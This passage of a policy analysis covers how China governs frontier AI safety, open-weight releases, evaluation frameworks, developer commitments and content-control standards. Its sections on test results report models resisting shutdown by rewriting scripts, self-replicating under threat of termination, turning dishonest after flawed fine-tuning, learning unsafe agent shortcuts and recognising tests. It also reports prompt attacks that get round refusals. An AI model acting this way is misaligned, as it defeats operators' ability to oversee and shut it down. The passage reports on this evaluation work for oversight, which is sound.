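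Several Chinese experts told Webster that China can wait before restricting open releases. They reason that American models are ahead, by roughly six months in Silicon Valley's estimate, so the Americans should encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next open release. This works only if someone recognises the danger in time. If an American laboratory discovers a problem eight months after release, a comparable Chinese model may already be public. The lead may also be shorter in some fields. CNAS reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a ranking for one kind of web programming.

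Many of the scholars in this debate now favour rules that vary with a model's capability. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at the court's discussion:

- Developers could publish basic, general-purpose technology after filing it with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

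Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on a system like this. They cite support from prominent scholars, a public explanation in July by a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, and the Commerce Ministry's discussions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. None of this is legislation, so the evidence better supports Webster's more cautious view that the government hasn't decided how to strike the balance. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. In October, a Concordia AI briefing described China's new export controls as "not the end of open weight", and in December DeepSeek said it would keep publishing weights.

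Any system of tiers would also need tests that place models in the right tier. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, wrote that open models didn't yet urgently need regulation but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. According to Concordia AI, they found that China lacked adequate ways to assess open models, track their spread and detect backdoors in foreign ones, and they proposed a permanent assessment centre bringing together industry, safety experts and regulators. If such a centre passed a dangerous model by mistake, a closed model's service could later be restricted, but an open model would stay in circulation.

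## The Shanghai frontier framework and its test results

China has a written procedure for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, though no law requires developers to use it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of this procedure, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025, at the time of Shanghai's World AI Conference. They released the current version, Framework 2.0, in July 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as state-backed.

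Many steps in Framework 2.0 assume that the developer controls how people use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) went through it stage by stage in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, identified the steps that stop working once anyone can download the weights, and proposed replacements. They wrote this companion for Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models. Z.AI publishes model weights itself, and it helped write this advice on when to publish them.

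### Stages, lines and zones

A developer that follows Framework 2.0 goes through six stages:

1. Identification: it works out how the model could cause severe harm.
2. Thresholds: it adopts red and yellow lines for each kind of harm.
3. Analysis: it tests the model to see whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. Evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigation: it applies the safeguards that the zone calls for, and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable.
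6. Governance: it sets up risk committees, review boards and lines of responsibility to keep the process going.

For the first stage, AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which predates Framework 2.0, sorts risks by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or the model's misjudgements in places such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widespread AI and existing social and economic institutions. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Under the Act, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk, but AI45Lab would class the same danger as misuse.

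Framework 2.0 defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. It specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. In an invented example, if the red line were an attack that cut off a city's electricity, a yellow line might be a model that completes most of the steps of such an attack on a practice network. The developer would then have some time to act before the model could complete the whole attack.

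The developer considers three things together to judge how close a model is to a line. The deployment environment (E) is where people use the model and under what controls. The threat source (T) is who or what could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Tse and colleagues pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

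A model that is good at finding the mistake in a failed laboratory experiment could reasonably be rated green in one setting and yellow or red in another. It could be green if a university offers it to its own biologists through a service that logs every request, because the environment is controlled and the likely users have little need of help. If the developer publishes the weights, the rating could rise to yellow or red, because the users may now include a group that has the materials for a pathogen but whose experiments keep failing. Troubleshooting could be the main obstacle for that group.

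The environment and the capability resemble two factors in TC260's grading scheme, but TC260 doesn't name the threat source. An assessor who used only the named factors therefore wouldn't have to ask who might want to misuse the system.

### What changes when the weights are public

For a hosted model in the yellow zone, Framework 2.0 relies on checks of customers' identities, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where and how people use the model. None of these reaches a downloaded copy, so the companion by Tse and colleagues changes what each zone means:

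| Zone | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, provided that modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Deploy with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while reviewing the release of weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release |

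Z.AI used the middle option for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only responses available in the companion are ones that others would have to carry out, such as the platforms that host copies.

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A developer should judge the open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves on release. Most people couldn't do that work themselves, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

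The companion also adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement rather than a formula or a separate test for each part. A model could therefore be acceptable where every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders and unacceptable where none does. But people can download weights from anywhere, so it isn't clear whose resilience a developer should consider. A cautious developer would consider that of the least prepared country the model is likely to reach, which might rule out many releases.

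Another part of the companion could relax the rules. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new model with what is already available, since a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. Models that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below them would get only light measures. This is sensible for a single release, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last. They recommend reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time, but don't say how large an increase should stop a release.

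### Beside the EU Code

The Shanghai framework and the EU Code's safety and security chapter follow nearly the same order. METR's sample policy, based on the EU chapter, also begins with identifying risks, then moves on to analyzing them and deciding whether to accept them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories also examine the nature and sources of each risk, including the model's capabilities. A developer that had done the E, T and C analysis would already have much of the material for this step.

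They differ more in who makes the decisions and who can check them:

| | Shanghai framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | One published set of red and yellow lines | Acceptance criteria that each signatory writes |
| Unacceptable risk | Restrictions on development and deployment | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable |
| Independent assessment | Outside audits for the most capable open models, in the companion | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
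| Reports to a regulator | No authority can demand them | Model reports and serious incident reports to the AI Office |
| Open weights | A companion that covers every stage | No separate procedure, but safeguards must withstand fine-tuning |

The common lines are an advantage of the Shanghai framework. Signatories of the EU Code write their own tiers, so a reader has to work out whether "high" means the same thing in two companies' policies. If Chinese developers all used the laboratory's lines, anyone could compare their results directly, and no developer could choose a limit just above its own model's score.

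The EU Code has an advantage because the AI Office can question and reject a signatory's reasoning. A Chinese developer could adopt the Shanghai framework and place its own model in the green zone without telling anyone how it reached that result. Internal review boards are useful, but they work for the management that wants to release the model.

On open weights, the companion is more specific than the EU Code. It lists the changes that a developer should simulate before release, including fine-tuning, direct editing of weights, compression, and merging with other models. A European signatory that planned to publish weights could use this list to show that it had tested its safeguards against a serious attack. However, Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies a published model for a harmful purpose.

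### The 2025 results

Shanghai AI Laboratory first applied its lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report published in the same month as the first version of the framework. The report covered seven areas and placed every tested model in the green or yellow zone, so none crossed a red line.

No model crossed even the yellow line in cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were also green for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow in those areas.

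Developers have since replaced the models tested, but these results remain the clearest example of how the zones work. They also show the method's main weakness, which is that the laboratory helped write the red lines, chose the tests and decided what the scores meant. Because it published the lines and the results in the same month, outsiders can't tell whether the lines were set before the scores were known. If a red line is set well beyond the abilities of current models, the tests will show that no model has crossed it.

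The results still have some value. The yellow results for reasoning models are harder to dismiss, since an institution that wanted only reassurance could have set those lines higher too. The differences between models are also more reliable than the zones. If one model copies itself more readily than another in the same test, that is true wherever the lines are set.

A zone also depends on assumptions about who will use the model and under what controls. Laboratory tests cannot check these assumptions because they measure only the capability part of the analysis. In 2025 the laboratory tested models from several developers, some of which published their models' weights, so a single zone for each model covers very different conditions of use.

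### Version 1.5

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026. The number 1.5 refers to this second technical report, not to a new version of the framework. The tests predate Framework 2.0 by five months.

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models that were available by the end of January. Eight came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7. The other five were American, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Seven of the 13 had public weights. None was the laboratory's own, which removes one conflict of interest. A state-backed institution might still find it awkward to announce that a leading Chinese company had crossed a red line.

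The update covered five of the original seven areas:

| Area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Harder and more realistic attack tests |
| Biological and chemical risks | Green or yellow | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Green or yellow | Much stronger persuasion by reasoning models |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty after training on slightly flawed data |
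| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Unsafe habits in agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A new scenario with limited resources |
| Collusion | Green or yellow | No update |

In their main findings, Liu and colleagues describe what the models did and which countermeasures helped, but they don't sort the models into zones. Applying the 2025 zones to the newer models would be a mistake, since Liu and colleagues give the jump in reasoning and coding ability as a reason for testing again.

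They divided cyber offence into two questions. The first is how much a model helps a human attacker. They measured this with capture-the-flag exercises from CyBench, a public set of tests, in which a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The models worked as agents inside an isolated computer with standard hacking tools. They quickly solved exercises of low and medium difficulty, and models with better general reasoning scored higher. But the models consistently failed exercises that needed long planning or difficult reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its source code). They usually succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at finding their own mistakes and trying another approach.

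The second question is whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex environments to a test called PACEbench, bringing the total to 32 across four kinds of scenario. A model has to find a weakness and turn it into a working attack, sometimes against active defences. This is closer to a real break-in than a set of separate puzzles.

The capture-the-flag results probably no longer describe what the best models can do. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework already cites models that completed multi-step simulated attacks. Concordia AI also reported, in an August 2026 headline, that its monitoring platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. An agent that fails because it can't recover from errors may also do better with different supporting software, even if the model is unchanged. A failed test therefore shows only what one set-up couldn't do in early 2026.

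Liu and colleagues tested how persuasive ten newly released models were. One model tried to change another's opinion through dialogue, and the score measured how far the opinion moved. Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier generations. The team also trained models to resist persuasion, which in the best case reduced the change of opinion by 62.36% without harming the model's general abilities.

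This countermeasure protects the model being persuaded, such as an agent that receives a dishonest argument from another agent, but it doesn't protect people. The test has a similar limit because its subjects are models. Researchers can run thousands of conversations with them at low cost, but an argument that persuades a model may not persuade a person, and vice versa. A European regulator would also want evidence from people.

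In their work on strategic deception, Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of their training data was flawed. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly. If this holds more widely, it is a particular problem for open models, because many companies fine-tune them on less carefully checked data. Tse and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

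The tests on uncontrolled AI research covered agents that store memories of past tasks and build their own tools. Over time such an agent may learn an unsafe shortcut and keep using it. This can happen without an attacker, unlike the planted memories on TC260's list. Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. They were less worried about OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, where contact with other agents didn't seem to make their behaviour less safe.

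For self-replication, the researchers studied whether a model would copy itself to other machines without supervision when resources were short and it was repeatedly threatened with termination. This is worth testing because an operator who can't find all the copies of a system can't reliably shut it down, although a model that can copy itself in a test might never do so in ordinary use.

Outsiders can repeat at least some of this work because AI45Lab has published DeepSafe, an evaluation toolkit that has more than 25 datasets and includes tests from the project. A critic who thinks the lines are in the wrong place can run those tests and propose different lines. But because the tests are public, developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or not, and the scores would then overstate how safe or capable a model is.

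### An outside test of DeepSeek

None of the 13 models in version 1.5 was from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, partly fills that gap and has the most recent results from either of the framework's authors. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, so it also updates the evidence on biology and chemistry for a few models. The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor from April and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

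DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some tests, and the evaluators thought it might reduce the knowledge someone needs to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

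Concordia AI stresses that a model that trails the leaders is not necessarily safe. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, which are separate safeguards around the model, improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

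DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. The two sides agreed in advance on a payment that didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, though Concordia AI also offers consulting services and presumably hopes for more commissions from developers. It published several unflattering numbers, which is some evidence that the terms worked. In one respect, the assessment was also more independent than the laboratory's reports, because the developer knew that an outsider would publish the result whatever it was.

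Concordia AI tested the model only from the outside, through an API, which is a weaker method than the companion framework recommends. Tse and colleagues write that such tests can establish only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They consider it necessary to try fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing its weights, and they want auditors to have full access to its internals. By the companion framework's standard, the November results can't show whether the open weights are safe, although DeepSeek may have run further tests.

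The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The evaluators warn that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test. It might have behaved better than usual because it suspected it was being observed, or resisted more than it would in real work because it treated the exercise as a game. The 40% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would resist an actual operator.

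The difference between the two figures still matters for the companion framework. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that it does. That same month, colleagues at Concordia AI found that a model with public weights resisted shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails, and many people will run it that way. One model in an artificial test is weak evidence, but Tse and colleagues said they would add loss of control if evidence of this kind appeared.

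## What Chinese developers have promised and what they publish

The Shanghai framework is voluntary for Chinese companies, so how each one handles frontier risks depends largely on its own promises. They have made most of these promises to a domestic industry association, and they publish much less about how they keep them than the leading American companies do. But their decisions about new models in the second half of 2026 were more cautious than their documents suggest.

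### Promises to the AI Industry Alliance

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.AI), MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek among them. The companies agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout development, and to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
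- test their models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would;
- strengthen data security;
- make their software and hardware infrastructure more secure;
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

A company could keep most of these promises with a small team and a few tests. The promises resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but Concordia AI found that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining when a risk becomes critical.

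The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, cooperates closely with the Alliance. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, but CAICT wanted the answers to compile best practices, and nobody can enforce the commitments.

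Thirteen companies signed a separate set of Alliance commitments on agent safety in early February 2026. Concordia AI mentions these commitments but doesn't report their terms or any means of checking them. After the OpenClaw agent spread through China, the Alliance also began security tests focused on cloud providers. These tests may matter more than the commitments because testers can find faults that a company didn't know about or didn't want to report.

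CAICT also tests models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark. Its first results that year covered agents that run on people's own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the systems, so readers can't use them to check whether a particular signatory kept its promises. The categories it announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only part of the new benchmark.

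*Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, highlighted the 17 companies' domestic commitments alongside version 2.0 of TC260's framework.

### Who has signed the EU Code or reported to the OECD

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, three of them Chinese, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. None of the three had signed the EU Code or submitted a report under the Hiroshima Code.

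| Company | EU Code | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | Own safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Published | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | Published | C |
| Meta | Declined | No | Signed | Published | D+ |
| Z.AI | No public position | No | Signed | Not published | D- |
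| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | No | Not signed | Not published | D- |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | No | Signed | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | No public position | No | Not signed | Not published | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | Not published | F |

DeepSeek's entry for its own framework is now out of date, because the company published a risk-management policy in December 2026.

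The Hiroshima column is weak evidence about the Chinese companies. The institute notes beside each one that the company isn't based in a G7 country, and Chinese companies have little reason to join a scheme that grew out of G7 diplomacy. Meta, xAI and Mistral are all based in G7 countries, and they hadn't reported either.

Chinese developers' silence on the EU Code is a little more informative, because the AI Act's duties apply to Chinese companies on the EU market whether or not they sign. Meta, by contrast, said publicly that it had declined to sign.

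Signing proves little by itself, since Mistral signed the EU Code and still received the lowest score of the nine companies, 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Z.AI 0.88.

The Seoul column contains the clearest case of a Chinese company not doing what it promised. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, but two years later Z.AI hadn't published one, and neither had Mistral. Z.AI has since helped write the open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework, but that is advice for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.AI to anything.

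### Company documents beside the EU Code's measures

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute searched the published policies of five American companies and the same three Chinese ones for passages matching the measures in the EU Code's safety and security chapter.

The Future of Life Institute compared how companies handled Measure 4.2, which covers whether to go ahead with a model. It found that Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer, and then passed it to the board. At OpenAI, an advisory group made a recommendation that the leadership could reject. Meta's policy referred to a leadership team without specifying who was on it, and xAI's didn't explain how the company reached its decisions. For DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud, the institute wrote "No safety framework publicly found".

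The Future of Life Institute's entries for all three companies use the same words under known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling (working out the steps by which a model could cause harm). The American entries weren't impressive either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described risk modelling in general terms, and none published its full risk models. But readers could see which risks each company had chosen and criticise the choice.

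The method could only find what companies had published, but the institute did learn a little more about Z.AI. The company had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety in three teams, and preferred not to disclose what the teams did. It also had a written policy of promptly telling the relevant regulator, and nobody else, if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk in tests. So Z.AI apparently had such a threshold but hadn't published it.

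The 2026 index is newer and broader, with 37 indicators. Its seven reviewers included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Z.AI's overall grade fell from D to D- in six months and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. All three received an F for risk assessment. Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, a category that includes performance on public safety tests. This put them ahead of Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks.

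### Published test results

Safety results for individual models are scarce too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
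|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

At least five of the nine companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI) had promised more transparency in the Alliance's 2024 commitments. The total includes models from before that promise, so it doesn't show whether disclosure has improved since. It also counts every release equally, although a small variant of an existing model may not need its own tests. The timing is harder to excuse, because 22 of the 31 results came out after launch, when anyone could already use the model and, if its weights were open, download it.

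The outside assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 also came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch. Concordia AI published it on 26 November 2026, and the model's name suggests a release in mid-August. The results can still inform DeepSeek's next model.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing the models themselves. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly tests models to track changes over time, and gives them a Risk Index in each of four areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers results up to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index any model had reached rose within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

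The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. These were among the most capable models of the time, so the index evidently depends on a model's safeguards as well as its dangerous abilities. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply and then fell. Those of DeepSeek and Qwen fell even though neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had a public safety framework at the time.

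In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that the two problems need different work. To prevent misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help making a pathogen, or filter out those requests before they reach it, and Chinese companies have years of practice at blocking forbidden answers. Neither method does much to stop a model from breaking rules to finish a legitimate task.

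In August, Concordia AI reported that its indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform only three weeks earlier, so part of the rise could come from changes in the tests. The 2025 percentages and the August rise may not be comparable.

### Release decisions since August 2026

Z.AI and Moonshot each had to decide in these months what to do with an open-weight model that was good at hacking, and they chose differently.

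Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages from August, delaying the weights but keeping the model's hacking ability. The model was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The vulnerabilities it had found included some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.AI presented the model as a help to defenders and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay's value therefore depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fixed before the weights were released.

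Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same announcement, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while trying to preserve its general programming skill.

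In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the filtered model succeeded 81% of the time and an unfiltered version 90.5%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still did better than the previous Kimi model, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of this ability without reversing it. As with the removal of weapons data, downloaders can't simply switch off the filtering, but it also makes the model less useful to defenders.

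A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exporting technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot must have decided to filter its training data before that proposal, because filtering happens before a model is trained, but it may have known the controls were coming.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. This rule is definite, but it depends on what other companies release. If another company publishes a stronger model, Moonshot can publish an equally strong one without breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in several of the policies they assessed.

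In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) said that ByteDance had reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. On 13 October, Seed, the company's AI research unit, announced its own department for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* cited a Chinese newspaper that described it as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Seed also began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

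Much of ByteDance Seed's new safety department is made up of people who already worked on safety. 郑 writes in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that it absorbed Seed's Responsible AI team and some members of its chat team, and that its head, Yan Lin, reports to the head of Seed. The department specifies how models should behave, evaluates the models, trains them for alignment, and runs safeguards and monitoring. Its stated aims include preventing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

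ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether the department takes part in release decisions, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. 郑 reasonably considers this the main open question. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 382 million active users in June, and a safety team that can only give advice may find it hard to delay a product of that size.

### Does a missing document mean a missing practice?

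In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulations rather than independent leadership on safety. It describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

The reply is that Chinese companies document their safety work for regulators rather than the public. CAICT collected details of safety teams and test data directly from the companies, and providers must file generative AI services with the CAC after a safety assessment. Z.AI's notification policy is addressed only to the regulator, while OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in the same situation. China Economic Review's article also acknowledges that companies may have run tests in private.

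The European system also depends heavily on documents that the public never sees. Besides their model reports, signatories of the EU Code keep internal documentation for at least ten years in case the AI Office asks for it. The difference is that anyone can look up what a European report must contain, including the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

It is less clear that the papers a Chinese company files with its regulator deal with frontier risks at all. The Future of Life Institute looked for the three companies' practices on reporting serious incidents and found legal duties to remove unlawful content and notify the authorities, which aren't directly about catastrophic events. A company could meet these duties in full without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Papers filed in Beijing are also of no use to a foreign hospital or ministry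 that runs a downloaded copy of the model.

Z.AI held back weights and Moonshot filtered its training data, although neither had a public framework that required it. The missing documents therefore don't show that Chinese companies do nothing about safety. But each decision covered a single model, and outsiders can't predict whether either company would do the same under more commercial pressure.

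Published policies are also inconclusive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, none of them Chinese. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, a hypothetical company combining the best of its peers' policies would score 54% overall, three times the median of about 18%. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

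Outsiders noticed that retreat because the earlier pledges were public. If Z.AI raised its threshold for unacceptable risk, only Z.AI and perhaps its regulator would know. DeepSeek made some of its rules public in its December policy, and its next release of weights will be the first that outsiders can compare with them.

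## Control of political and other content

TC260 treats a chatbot that produces illegal information as unsafe, much as it does one that leaks personal data. Version 1.0 of its framework said this could happen because a model repeats illegal or extreme material from its training data, or because a user asks for such material and the service lacks strong protection against it. The remedies were also technical, with developers filtering the training data and providers detecting untruthful or unexpected output and dealing with it as the law requires. TC260 kept this approach in version 3.0.

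Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, so the Party's concerns about content and about runaway AI may be more closely related than they appear from abroad.

The framework leaves the definition of illegal information to binding rules, and a national standard turns those rules into a test with pass marks.

### From core socialist values to a list of risks

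The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise its contents in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers that break the rules face penalties under several other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a safety assessment and a filing with the CAC before launch.

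The core socialist values are a Party slogan of twelve ideals, including prosperity, patriotism and honesty, and engineers could not test a model for them directly. The prohibitions are more concrete, but "harming the nation's image" could still cover anything from a forged document to an accurate news report, so companies needed criteria they could measure.

TC260 published the first version in February 2024 as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. A draft national standard followed in May 2024 and largely repeated it, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025.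 It has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which doesn't bind companies by itself. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing with the regulator, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has little reason to ignore the standard's test.

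The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | At least 50 | At least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | At least 50 | At least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | At least 20 | No minimum |
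| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | At least 20 | No minimum |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content, for example in medical services | At least 20 | No minimum |

Only three of the 31 entries are mainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or instability. Most of the others are familiar from European law. Bit Wise nevertheless concludes that the standard's priority is political censorship, because the strictest requirements apply to the first category. The table supports this reading, although the standard requires just as many test questions per risk for discrimination as for the first category.

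### Training data and question banks

Before collecting data, a developer checks a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website. It must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means any of the 29 risks in the first four categories. The developer repeats the check on the collected data, then filters all of it with keywords, manual checks or classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories.

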